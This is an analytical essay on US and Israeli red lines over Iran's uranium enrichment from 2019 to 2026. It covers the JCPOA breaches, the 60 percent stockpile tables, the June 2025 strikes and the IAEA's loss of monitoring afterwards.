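The United States had just made the stockpile limit harder to keep. That month it stopped waiving its sanctions on transfers of Iran's surplus uranium abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. Iran could still have stayed under the limit by diluting the surplus, so the American decision gave Iran a grievance but did not force a breach.

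### The first breaches

On 1 July 2019 inspectors found that Iran had 205.0 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, 2.2 kilograms over the limit. The excess contained about 80 grams of U-235. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) shows that 184.1 kilograms of the stockpile was in gas form and the rest was in oxide, fuel and scrap. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the step "our right reserved in the nuclear deal", according to RFE/RL's *UN Watchdog Verifies Iran Exceeded Cap On Uranium Stockpile* (2019), and his ministry described it as reversible.

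A week later Iran told the IAEA that it was enriching to about 4.5 percent at Natanz, and the agency confirmed with its online monitors that the level was above 3.67 percent. Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to the Supreme Leader, had justified 5 percent by saying that the Bushehr power reactor needed it, although Russia was still supplying the reactor's fuel.

The European parties said their commitment depended on Iran's full compliance, while Russia and China blamed American sanctions. No government immediately began the dispute procedure, which could have ended with the return of UN sanctions. President Emmanuel Macron of France sent an envoy to Tehran instead. Britain, France and Germany were also setting up a payment channel to get around American sanctions, but it seemed unable to handle oil, which Iran most wanted to sell. The United States had given up its seat on the Joint Commission,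 so it called a meeting of the IAEA's board, which had no authority to rule on breaches of the JCPOA.

Iran had good reason to take these steps in the open. It could bargain only with a stock that other governments knew about, and European governments could not dismiss one that inspectors had just weighed. Iran announced each step in advance, kept it small, and could offer to reverse it by diluting or exporting uranium in return for sanctions relief. Brewer and Nephew expected Iran to adjust the pace to other governments' reactions, and wrote that it wanted inspectors to see everything. Inspections also lowered the risk of an attack, because governments that could watch the programme had less reason to fear a sudden dash for a bomb.

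### A line at one year

In late May 2019 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said that any expansion of Iranian enrichment would be a deliberate attempt to shorten breakout time. His statement implied an American red line at the one-year breakout time that the JCPOA had provided, even though the administration had left that agreement. On 1 July the White House went further, saying that it had been a mistake ever to let Iran enrich and demanding a return to zero enrichment.

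Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, made four objections, which he and Brewer expanded that summer. They granted that a clear marker would have some use, because Iran had heard American aims ranging from a renegotiated deal to regime change, and early firmness might prevent a worse crisis later. But they thought one year was the wrong marker.

They argued that a breakout time of a little under a year was not an emergency. Even if Iran made 30 to 50 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, it would need many months to make enough for a bomb, and would then have to enrich it further in front of inspectors. Washington had lived with a much shorter breakout time before 2015.

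They also doubted that Iran could tell where the line was. Breakout estimates rest on so many assumptions that the two governments were unlikely to agree on when breakout time fell below twelve months. Iran would judge the danger by what others had tolerated. It had held several tonnes of low-enriched uranium for years without being bombed, and Israel's 2012 line had seemed to allow about 200 kilograms at 20 percent. Trump had also made threats against Iran and North Korea and not carried them out.

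The administration had left the deal and was already trying to end Iran's oil exports, so further sanctions would add little and few other penalties short of war remained. If Iran crossed the line, Washington would have to choose between air strikes over a minor breach and doing nothing, and doing nothing would weaken more important threats later.

Brewer and Nephew thought a secret plant was a more likely route to a bomb than Natanz, where inspectors would catch a breakout within days. They therefore cared more about protecting the inspectors' access than about the one-year breakout margin. Nephew was reassured that Rouhani had not threatened to reduce that access.

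Iran's breakout time soon fell below one year. By early 2021 one estimate put it as low as 2.7 months, according to JINSA's *Red Lines Can Help Address Iran’s Nuclear Escalation*. Its author, John Hannah, a former national security adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, counted around 1,000 Iranian entities that Trump had sanctioned without slowing enrichment. After losing the 2020 election, Trump reportedly asked about a military strike and dropped the idea when his advisers warned of a major war. This bears out the objection that Trump had no suitable penalty. Nephew's confidence about access proved justified for less than two years.

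Hannah concluded that the United States needed better red lines. In June 2020 he had suggested drawing them at 20 percent enrichment and at any serious cut in inspections. No government announced either line, and by February 2021 Iran had crossed both. He admitted that nobody could prove an announcement would have stopped Iran.

### To 20 percent, then 60

Iran had resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, which the JCPOA also forbade. A year later an attack killed the scientist who had led its past weapons work. Many people, including Hannah, attributed the killing to Israel, and the Iranian parliament responded with a law that sped up the breaches. On 31 December 2020 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would enrich to 20 percent at Fordow, and it began on 4 January 2021 with 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges. Inspectors were present to remove the agency's seal from the feed cylinder, according to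 World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi*.

Abbas Araghchi, the deputy foreign minister, said that Iran would return to its commitments if the other parties returned to theirs. Press TV (2021), the Iranian state broadcaster, also quoted him as saying "we don't need enrichment beyond 20 percent". Netanyahu said that only an intention to build a military nuclear programme could explain the step, according to an AFP report on the website SpaceWar.

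On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its remaining JCPOA commitments, including the Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit places beyond its declared nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano as the IAEA's director general, flew to Tehran and negotiated a compromise. The agency's cameras would keep recording for three months, but it would see the recordings only if Iran got sanctions relief. Iran was now bargaining with inspection data as well as uranium, and any gap in that data would be permanent, whereas enriched uranium can be diluted later.

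In April 2021 an explosion and a power cut damaged the underground enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. On 13 April Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it would enrich to 60 percent, which it had never done before. Four days later inspectors verified that it had started in a smaller pilot plant at the same site. Rouhani called the decision a response, the Iranian state news agency IRNA reported. The sabotage had probably reduced Iran's output of low-enriched uranium, but it also gave Iran an opportunity to raise the enrichment level. Iran was holding indirect talks with the new Biden administration about restoring the nuclear deal, so the announcement was a threat as well as a reprisal.

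The civilian case for 60 percent enrichment was weak. By February 2023 Iran had put 1.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level into targets for the Tehran research reactor. That total was unchanged in October 2024, although the stock of 60 percent gas had doubled by then.

Talks to restore the JCPOA failed, and Iran responded to each new complaint from the IAEA's board by reducing monitoring or expanding enrichment. On 8 June 2022 the board censured Iran for not cooperating with inquiries into undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran asked the agency to remove the equipment it had installed under the JCPOA, including 27 cameras and the online monitor that had confirmed the 2019 breach. The board passed another resolution on 17 November, and three days later Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent at Fordow too.

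Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants and could weigh their output, but they had lost track of the production of centrifuges, centrifuge parts and uranium concentrate. The agency later concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record it needed for a confident count.

### The 83.7 percent particles

On 16 January 2023, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Fordow without advance notice. Later that day Iran changed the way two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges were connected without telling the agency, in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, five days later. On 22 January they took environmental samples, which pick up microscopic particles, at the point where the enriched gas leaves the cascades. Some particles contained up to 83.7 percent U-235,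 according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow, or while operators were replacing a feed cylinder. In April 2021 samples from the pilot plant at Natanz had reached 63 percent, and the IAEA found that consistent with fluctuations Iran had experienced there. The overshoot at Fordow was much larger, at 24 percentage points.

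*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found the explanation hard to accept because Iran had reported earlier fluctuations and should have reported this one. If Iran had not noticed it, it was running its cascades with little regard for criticality, the danger that too much highly enriched uranium in one place will start a chain reaction.

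On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60 percent product since November and found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent. The cylinder was therefore not full of near-weapons-grade gas, but a small quantity at 84 percent would have been undetectable once mixed in, and the test could not show whether any enrichment to that level was intentional. Iran agreed to more frequent inspections at Fordow. That May the agency reported that it had no further questions about the 84 percent particles for the time being.

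The episode also showed a weakness in any limit expressed as a percentage. Most people assumed that Israel and the United States had drawn their last line at 90 percent, but neither government had said how much material at that level would count. If the particles had been at 90 percent, it would have been unclear whether Iran had crossed the line, and Iran's explanation would have been just as hard to disprove.

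### An undeclared line at 90 percent

In June 2021 President Joe Biden promised that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch". That November his envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said the United States would not sit idly by if the programme got "too close for comfort". Neither man specified an enrichment level. In March 2023 Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an even looser limit, telling Congress that the American concern was a "fielded nuclear weapon". Israeli officials were more specific, indicating in June 2023 that Iran understood enrichment to 90 percent to be Israel's red line.

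Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, urged the Biden administration to decide which advances were worth threatening force to prevent. For years American presidents had not needed to specify this, because Iran was months or years from having enough material for a bomb. By December 2021 it was probably about a month away. Iran would need another year or two to build a missile warhead, but that work would be much harder to detect and stop because inspectors do not track it.

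The case for 90 percent was that enrichment had already passed the other conspicuous levels and that Iran had no plausible civilian use for weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors could also measure enrichment, unlike warhead research. By the four tests that Nicholas Miller and Dan Altman proposed, the line is neither arbitrary nor especially imprecise, although the Fordow particles showed that it must specify a minimum quantity. Its weaknesses are in verification and in what it leaves out.

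Brewer and Miller identified two flaws in the red line. Iran could expel the inspectors before crossing it, and other governments would have to guess whether Iran had crossed it. Breakout time could also become so short that Iran could make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium between inspections.

A government can partly fix the first of these problems by treating an expulsion as a breach in itself, as Graham Allison in effect suggested in 2012. But Iran has reduced access in smaller ways. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement formally allows this, though the agency complained that the withdrawal seriously affected its work.

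The second flaw became more serious as Iran's stock grew. In late 2024 the 335 IR-6 centrifuges making 60 percent uranium at Fordow could supply about 2,000 SWU a year. Starting from 60 percent feed, they would need about three and a half weeks to produce one significant quantity at 90 percent with the usual tails, or about eleven days if the operators left the tails at 20 percent, which wastes uranium. These rough figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, and Iran had thousands of other centrifuges. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the realistic breakout time at "one or two weeks".

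Inspectors did a full check at Fordow every month, which would have been too slow to catch a move to 90 percent in time. They also made unannounced visits at two hours' notice, and in January 2023 one of these caught the altered cascades within five days. Laboratory analysis of the particles took up to four weeks. A threat to act at 90 percent was therefore workable in 2024 only if inspectors came often, recognised what they saw without waiting for a laboratory, and reported to governments that were ready to attack within days.

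In *A Joint American-Israeli Redline on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2023), JINSA analysts Blaise Misztal and Jonathan Ruhe argued for a red line short of a finished weapon. They proposed that the United States and Israel forbid Iran to have all three components of a weapon (the material, a working design and a means of delivery), even unassembled. They objected to the assumption that Iran would enrich to 90 percent before starting on the weapon. The American wartime bomb project did both at once, and its workers designed and made the parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine months.

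This would have settled the old argument in Israel's favour by drawing the line at capability rather than a weapon, but it would have been as hard to tell when Iran had crossed that line as when it had passed Israel's "point of no return". The argument that weapons work could proceed alongside enrichment still counts against relying on 90 percent alone. In 2024, according to press reports that JINSA cites, American and Israeli officials learned of Iranian computer modelling relevant to a bomb, and Washington privately warned Tehran. The Biden administration was evidently watching weapons research as well as enrichment, but it announced no red line for either.

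### Growing the stock or raising the level

In August 2024 JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout*, by Gabriel Noronha, recommended a public line that was "firm but not overly precise". It should tell Iran what was unacceptable without being so detailed that it allowed everything short of the limit or left another route to the same end. Governments could keep more exact limits private, which Noronha thought would help officials resist the habit of accepting what they had called intolerable a year earlier.

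He also wanted other steps to come before any announcement, including congressional authorisation for the use of force, visible deliveries of munitions to Israel, and stronger American responses to Iranian attacks elsewhere. He thought Iran would not believe the threat without them. He also thought that even a credible red line could oblige the United States to act while its forces were busy in another war.

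Noronha disagrees with Brewer and Miller mainly about which error is worse. A precise line at 90 percent implies to Iran that 60 percent is safe. Noronha conceded that 90 percent was the next logical level for a line, but said it left little margin above 60 percent. A broad line leaves Iran to guess, and Brewer and Nephew had objected in 2019 that guessing could start a war by mistake. Noronha answered that Iran would stay further back if it had seen the United States use force. That may be so, but a loosely worded line also makes it easier for the government that drew it to decide that it has not been crossed.

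He said Iran could escalate "horizontally" by accumulating more uranium at 5, 20 or 60 percent, or "vertically" by enriching to 90 percent. He thought the first would bring little more than expressions of concern and the second might bring an attack. Iran's record fits this well, since after April 2021 it declared no level above 60 percent while its stock at that level kept growing.

The following table gives the amount of uranium in Iran's gas enriched to 60 percent. The figures come from the IAEA's reports of February 2023 and November 2024 and from JINSA's account of the IAEA's May 2024 report. The earlier figure in each pair is the later one minus the increase that the agency reported. The last column divides the U-235 by 25 kilograms, ignoring the U-235 that further enrichment would leave in the tails.

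| Date | Uranium at up to 60 percent | U-235 it contains | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 62.3 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg | 53 kg | 2.1 |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 73 kg | 2.9 |
| May 2024 | 142.1 kg | 85 kg | 3.4 |
| August 2024 | 164.7 kg | 99 kg | 4.0 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 109 kg | 4.4 |

These figures are for the mass of uranium alone. The Institute for Science and International Security gives the same October 2024 stock as 269.7 kilograms of UF6.

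The stock grew by 34 kilograms in the year to February 2024 and by 61 kilograms in the next eight months. Misztal and Ruhe noticed the slower pace in September 2023 but were not reassured, because Iran already had enough for several bombs. Noronha believed that Iran had traded a limited reduction in enrichment for relief from some sanctions. If he was right, both governments were treating the size of the stock as negotiable while the enrichment level stayed fixed.

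Once Iran had enough 60 percent uranium for one bomb, adding more did little to shorten the time to the first but increased the number that could follow. Noronha estimated in 2024 that Iran could make eight bombs' worth of weapons-grade uranium in a month, counting its less enriched stocks. A larger stock would also be easier to divide among several hiding places, so that some of it would survive an attack. Noronha recommended that governments decide how much 20 and 60 percent material they could accept. He also noted that 60 percent uranium could itself fuel a crude device, which Iran might smuggle to its target if it had no dependable missile. A red line at 90 percent would not restrict the growth or dispersal of the 60 percent stock, or its use in a crude device.

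By October 2024 Iran also had 839.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. That is about 1,240 kilograms as UF6, five times the 250 kilograms on which Netanyahu had based his 2012 red line. He had been prime minister again since the end of 2022, and Israel had not attacked the enrichment plants over this stockpile.

### The offer to stop at 182 kilograms

Grossi returned to Tehran in November 2024, a few days after Trump's re-election. In talks on 14 November, Iran raised the possibility of not adding to its 60 percent stock. Two days later, inspectors at Fordow and Natanz verified that Iran had begun preparing to stop the increase, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Murphy (2024), in *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock as IAEA Resolution Looms*, reported for Reuters that the offer depended on the IAEA board not passing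 a new censure resolution, which Western governments were preparing for that week.

A freeze would have left Iran with material for about four bombs and a breakout time of a week or two. It would still have stopped the stock from growing, which no red line covered, and inspectors could have checked it. To get it, the Western governments would have had to drop a separate complaint. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, the resolution concerned Iran's cooperation with inspectors and nuclear material that it had never accounted for. The governments could reasonably fear that accepting the condition would teach Iran to enrich more whenever it wanted to escape criticism. But Iran had answered the resolutions of June and November 2022 by removing cameras and enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow, so they also had reason to expect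 that another resolution would bring further enrichment. The board passed the resolution on 21 November, and Iran kept adding to the stock.

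## Why force was used below 90 percent in 2025

American and Iranian negotiators began new talks in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office. By then Iran was adding to its 60 percent stock about five times as fast as it had the previous autumn. The negotiators argued over much lower enrichment levels, first 3.67 percent and then zero.

### From 3.67 percent to zero in a day

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks*, Netanyahu said in a video on 7 April, before the talks opened, that an effective agreement would have to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme completely, under American supervision. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, then held a first, mostly indirect meeting with Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister. On 14 April Witkoff told Fox News that Iran could enrich up to 3.67 percent, the JCPOA's cap, and that a deal would focus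 on monitoring and on banning weapons work. The next day he wrote on X that Iran "must stop and eliminate its nuclear enrichment and weaponization program".

Between Witkoff's two statements, American critics of Iran accused the administration of reviving Obama's deal, according to The Hill's *Trump envoy backtracks on remarks about limiting Iran's nuclear program*. On 16 April, Republican congressman Mike Lawler quoted the second statement back to Witkoff and urged him to uphold it "as a redline" (Lawler 2025, *Letter to Witkoff on Potential Iran Deal*).

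The American position stayed unclear for another month. On 7 May Vice President JD Vance ruled out any enrichment programme that could lead Iran to a bomb, which the Arms Control Association thought might leave room for a small programme. On 18 May Witkoff told ABC News that the United States could not allow "even 1 percent of an enrichment capability". He called this a "very, very clear red line", saying that enrichment "enables weaponization". The White House said it was "100 percent committed" to this red line, according to S&P Global's *US, Iran spar over uranium enrichment* (2025).

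Iran answered that it would keep enriching "with or without a deal", as Sharifi (2025) reported in *As US Pushes For Zero Enrichment, Iran Insists It Won't Give Up*. Khamenei ruled out both zero enrichment and any arrangement that left Iran wholly dependent on foreign fuel. But Iranian officials, including Araghchi, said that Iran would lower its enrichment level and deal with its highly enriched stock, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran wanted the same treatment as other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it also valued enrichment as insurance. If Washington abandoned another agreement, it could restore sanctions quickly, while Iran would need far longer to rebuild its leverage without centrifuges.

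Witkoff's red line of zero enrichment was unlike most of the earlier ones. Iran could have respected a limit of 20 or 90 percent by not enriching past it. But Iran had been enriching since 2006, so it was already over a limit of zero and could comply only by dismantling its plants. Witkoff was also stating what the United States would accept in a deal, rather than what would bring an attack.

### Was zero a bargaining position?

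Some advocates of zero enrichment suspected that the administration was not serious about demanding it. Michael Doran of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, argued in *Trump Tore Up Obama's Iran Deal* that Witkoff's April reversal had been more rhetorical than substantive. His evidence was mainly the atmosphere and format of the talks. Better evidence came at the end of May, when Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, took a written American proposal to Tehran. According to accounts cited by the Arms Control Association, the proposal would have let Iran keep limited enrichment at home until a regional consortium was ready to replace it. Meanwhile, Trump was publicly calling for complete elimination.

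If those accounts are right, the United States was flexible about timing, but Iran would still have ended up relying on a consortium, which Khamenei had rejected. The public demand may well have been a bargaining position, but the private one still went beyond anything Iran had said it could accept.

The Arms Control Association thought the two sides could have compromised. It proposed a 5 percent enrichment cap, a ceiling on total enrichment capacity, dilution of the 60 percent uranium to 20 percent and daily access for inspectors. These measures might have restored a breakout time of three or four months, which it considered long enough for governments to try other responses before using force. Because Iranian engineers would keep their knowledge, it thought insisting on zero enrichment would have added little safety and prevented a deal. Witkoff argued for zero because a plant able to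 make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Trump's objection that the JCPOA's limits would expire also supported zero.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio added, incorrectly, that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium. Brazil, Japan and others do too. The IAEA reported in May that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing highly enriched uranium. This supports capping Iran's enrichment at reactor grade but does little to support banning it.

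The mediator said the fifth round of talks, which ended in Rome in late May, had made "some but not conclusive progress". A sixth was due in Oman on the weekend of 14 June, according to UN News' *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025), but it did not take place, so it is not known whether Washington would have settled for less.

### Nine bombs' worth

Iran had sped up its production of 60 percent uranium on 5 December 2024, two weeks after the IAEA board censured it. Operators at Fordow began feeding the two cascades that made this uranium with gas enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. Going from 20 to 60 percent takes about a quarter of the separative work of going from 5 to 60, so the same machines could make several times as much. Murphy (2025) reported in *Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock jumps, IAEA reports say* that Iran's output rose from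 between 6 and 9 kilograms a month to between 35 and 40.

This table shows the uranium in Iran's gas at the two enrichment levels in 2025, along with the U-235 in the 60 percent stock divided by 25 kilograms, as before. The IAEA later estimated the June figures from Iranian declarations, inspections up to 12 June and the plants' past output.

| Date | Uranium at up to 60 percent | U-235 it contains | Significant quantities | Uranium at up to 20 percent |
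|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 274.8 kg | 165 kg | 6.6 | 606.8 kg |
| 17 May | 408.6 kg | 245 kg | 9.8 | 274.5 kg |
| 13 June | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 | 184.1 kg |

The last column suggests that the fast growth could not have continued for long without a change at Fordow. Iran was using up its 20 percent gas, and at the rate of late May and early June the remaining 184 kilograms would have lasted about eight weeks. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it planned to make more by feeding 5 percent gas into a unit at Fordow that had so far produced only reactor-grade uranium, and by replacing older centrifuges there with faster ones.

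Breakout time was already so short that the extra uranium hardly changed it. In late May 2025, the Arms Control Association estimated that breakout would take days and that Iran could have enough weapons-grade uranium for eight to ten bombs within weeks.

### 12 to 22 June

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025). The board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), mentions the highly enriched stock only in its preamble, as a serious concern. Iran's atomic energy organisation had argued that the Non-Proliferation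 Treaty does not forbid 60 percent enrichment, and the board did not find otherwise. The board also expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to examine it on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel attacked that day.

When Israel attacked in June 2025, nobody had reported Iran enriching to 90 percent. Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, and found both working as before, enriching to at most 60 percent. Israel bombed Natanz and Iran's missile forces. It also killed about 14 nuclear scientists, according to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM. On 22 June (the evening of 21 June in Washington), American aircraft struck three nuclear sites. At Fordow they used a heavy penetrating bomb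 that Israel lacked, according to Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025).

### The reasons given

Netanyahu explained the attack in a televised address, which Israel Hayom's *Netanyahu's historic words* (2025) reproduces. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. That matches the IAEA's May figure for Iran's 60 percent uranium divided by 42 kilograms, the amount the agency counts as enough for one bomb. He also said that in recent months Iran had taken steps it had never taken before "to weaponize this enriched uranium", and that it was preparing to build tens of thousands of ballistic missiles within three years. He cited Iran's refusal to give up enrichment, a demand he credited to Trump. He mentioned no percentage and did not claim that Iran had crossed a red line. He came closest to this when he repeated Israel's old position that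 it would never let Iran develop the means to destroy it.

A few days later Israel's ambassador in Geneva, Daniel Meron, told the Conference on Disarmament that a "critical development in Iran's covert nuclear weapons program" had prompted the operation, but he did not say what the development was. In *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron* (2025) he called 60 percent uranium "military-grade" and forecast 10,000 Iranian missiles within three years and 20,000 within six, a lower forecast than Netanyahu's.

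Trump justified the use of force by saying that Iran had been weeks away from having a nuclear bomb. Experts told PolitiFact that Iran had been close to having bomb-grade uranium but would have needed several months to two years to make a bomb ready to launch (Sherman, 2025).

Trump's intelligence agencies had not supported him. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*). She also said that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were breaking a decades-old taboo by discussing such weapons in public. In their written assessment, quoted in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast 2025),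 the agencies added that pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had probably grown. Days after Israel attacked, Lillis and Cohen (2025) reported for CNN in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* that the agencies still saw no active effort to build a weapon. According to Ynet, Trump replied "I don't care what she said" when asked about Gabbard's testimony.

The published estimates look wildly inconsistent until one notices that they refer to different things.

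| Estimate by | What Iran would have | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Days |
| Trump | A nuclear bomb | Weeks |
| Netanyahu | A nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
| Sherman's experts | A bomb ready to launch | Months to two years |
| American intelligence, per Lillis and Cohen | A weapon it could deliver to a chosen target | Up to three years |

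Of these estimates, only Trump's is hard to defend, because Iran could have produced the weapons-grade uranium in weeks but not a working bomb. Netanyahu's is plausible. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that American analysts judged that summer that the bombing had pushed Iran's timeline back to as much as a year, which implies that they had previously thought it shorter. All these estimates assume that Iran had decided to build a weapon, which was the main point of disagreement.

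### A limit on the stockpile

One explanation is that Israel had a limit on the quantity of 60 percent uranium and Iran exceeded it. Iran's stock was about two and a half times what it had been the previous October, and Netanyahu put it first among his reasons for attacking. His office responded to the IAEA's May report on the day it came out, a Saturday, when he rarely makes statements. It called on the world to "act now to stop Iran" (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says*). Israel attacked thirteen days later.

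No government had named a quantity of enriched uranium as a red line. Iran had passed one bomb's worth by October 2022 and four by the summer of 2024, and nobody bombed it either time. There is no physical threshold between four and the nine it had in 2025. A government could reasonably decide that nine was too many, but Iran could not have known where that limit was.

The choice of targets does not fit a red line based on stockpile size especially well. Destroying centrifuges stops a stockpile from growing but leaves the existing uranium gas usable, unless the attack also reaches the cylinders that hold it. After the bombing, Israel and the United States could not say what had happened to most of Iran's stockpile.

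### A limit on weapons work

The second possibility is that Iran crossed an unannounced line by starting work on the weapon itself. Netanyahu and Meron alleged that it had started such work. This would explain why Israel killed scientists and why it attacked when it did, after the stock had been growing for years. American officials had already privately warned Tehran in 2024 about computer modelling relevant to a bomb, so Iran had some notice that other governments were watching this kind of work.

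Israel published nothing in June 2025 that would let outsiders test the allegation, and the inspectors' evidence helps only a little. When the IAEA visited Isfahan on 13 May, equipment for making uranium metal, the form needed for a bomb's core, was ready to operate, but Iran had put no nuclear material through it. That is weak evidence against a rush to build a weapon at declared sites. Inspectors had been unable to visit undeclared sites since February 2021, so they would probably have missed secret work there.

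The American and Israeli accounts can partly be reconciled. An earlier report from the office Gabbard later headed, covered by VOA, had found that Iran was doing things that "better position it" to produce a weapon if it chose to. Israel could treat such preparations as steps towards a bomb, while American analysts waited for an order from Khamenei. Netanyahu had argued in 2012 that other governments should not wait, because such work was too easy to hide. If Israeli intelligence had found new preparations, both governments could have been telling the truth. But the claim that Iran's steps were "never taken before" is a strong one, and anyone without access to the intelligence has only the word of the government that launched the attack.

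### Opportunity

The third explanation, which does not depend on a threshold, is that Israel had wanted to destroy the enrichment plants for two decades and by 2025 could attack them at much less risk. Gabbard told the Senate in March that the fighting since 2023 had degraded Iran's "proxies and defenses". Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had been Iran's main means of punishing an Israeli attack, was badly weakened, and the Syrian government that had helped Iran supply it had fallen. Netanyahu listed both successes in his address. Iran's own missile attacks in April and October 2024 had done limited damage, which American intelligence took as a sign of the "shortcomings of Iran's conventional military options" (quoted in Iran Times 2025).

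Israeli statements also suggest that Israel feared losing its chance to attack. Meron called the moment "the last window of opportunity". He was speaking of Iran's progress towards a bomb, but the missile forecasts imply another deadline. If Iran had built 20,000 missiles, attacking its nuclear plants would have become far more dangerous for Israel, whatever the level of enrichment. Ehud Barak had made a similar argument about Fordow in 2011. When the war ended, Netanyahu treated the missiles as a threat equal to the bomb, saying that Israel had removed "two existential threats" (Netanyahu 2025, *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*).

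Talks between the United States and Iran may have given Israel a third deadline. The reported American proposal would have allowed some enrichment for a time, while Israeli officials refused to accept any nuclear industry in Iran, according to Israel Hayom's *Contrary to Israel's position, Witkoff retreats from key principles in nuclear negotiations* (2025). In late May, Trump said he had told Netanyahu to hold off while the talks continued. An agreement would have made an attack much harder to justify, and Israel struck days before the next round of talks.

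Meron's legal argument also fits this account. He placed the operation "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict" with Iran. On that view, the attack did not require Iran to cross an enrichment threshold first.

Opportunity alone does not explain the timing, because Iran was already exposed by the end of 2024 and Israel waited more than six months. Trump's wish to try negotiation probably explains much of the delay, and preparation may explain the rest, but the public statements do not establish when Israel decided to attack. The opportunity also does not show that the stated fears were false, since a government that sincerely feared an Iranian bomb would also choose to attack when doing so was least risky.

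Opportunity is a more persuasive explanation for the American strikes. In late 2020, advisers had talked Trump out of bombing Iran by warning of a major war. By the time he ordered the strikes in June 2025, Israel had already started the war, and Iran had fought for more than a week without widening it. A New York Times account circulated by the Carnegie Endowment described Trump as having shifted "under pressure from Israel". Iran's enrichment level had not changed during that week, and American agencies had not announced a new judgement about its intentions. The demand for zero enrichment gave Trump a reason to attack the plants, but he had been making that demand while asking Israel to wait.

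The evidence best fits the explanation that Israel attacked because Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium made it less willing to wait, and the weakness of Iran and its allies made waiting unnecessary. Israel's allegation of weapons work could change that judgement if Israel substantiated it. The enrichment level explains the least, because Iran had produced 60 percent uranium for more than four years before anyone bombed its plants.

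Iran had apparently treated enrichment to 60 percent as safe, or at least safer than 90 percent. Israeli officials had indicated in 2023 that 90 percent was their red line. They never promised not to attack over a lower level, but that was the natural inference. According to PISM, American intelligence believed that Iran was content to stay on the threshold of a weapon because that position deterred attack. It did so for several years, while Hezbollah was strong.

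## The 2026 war and a stockpile no one can measure

Inspectors last worked at Iran's enrichment plants in the days before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The IAEA withdrew all its staff for their safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Brewer and Miller had warned in 2021 that a red line at 90 percent would fail if Iran removed the inspectors before crossing it. The bombing drove the inspectors out instead, and Iran then kept them away from the bombed plants.

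### The last figure

The IAEA still puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, but that figure is for 13 June 2025. According to the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest. The IAEA said it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make them.

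The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In late July 2025 it told Iran that a check was already overdue by that standard. By the start of December 2026 the check was more than sixteen months late.

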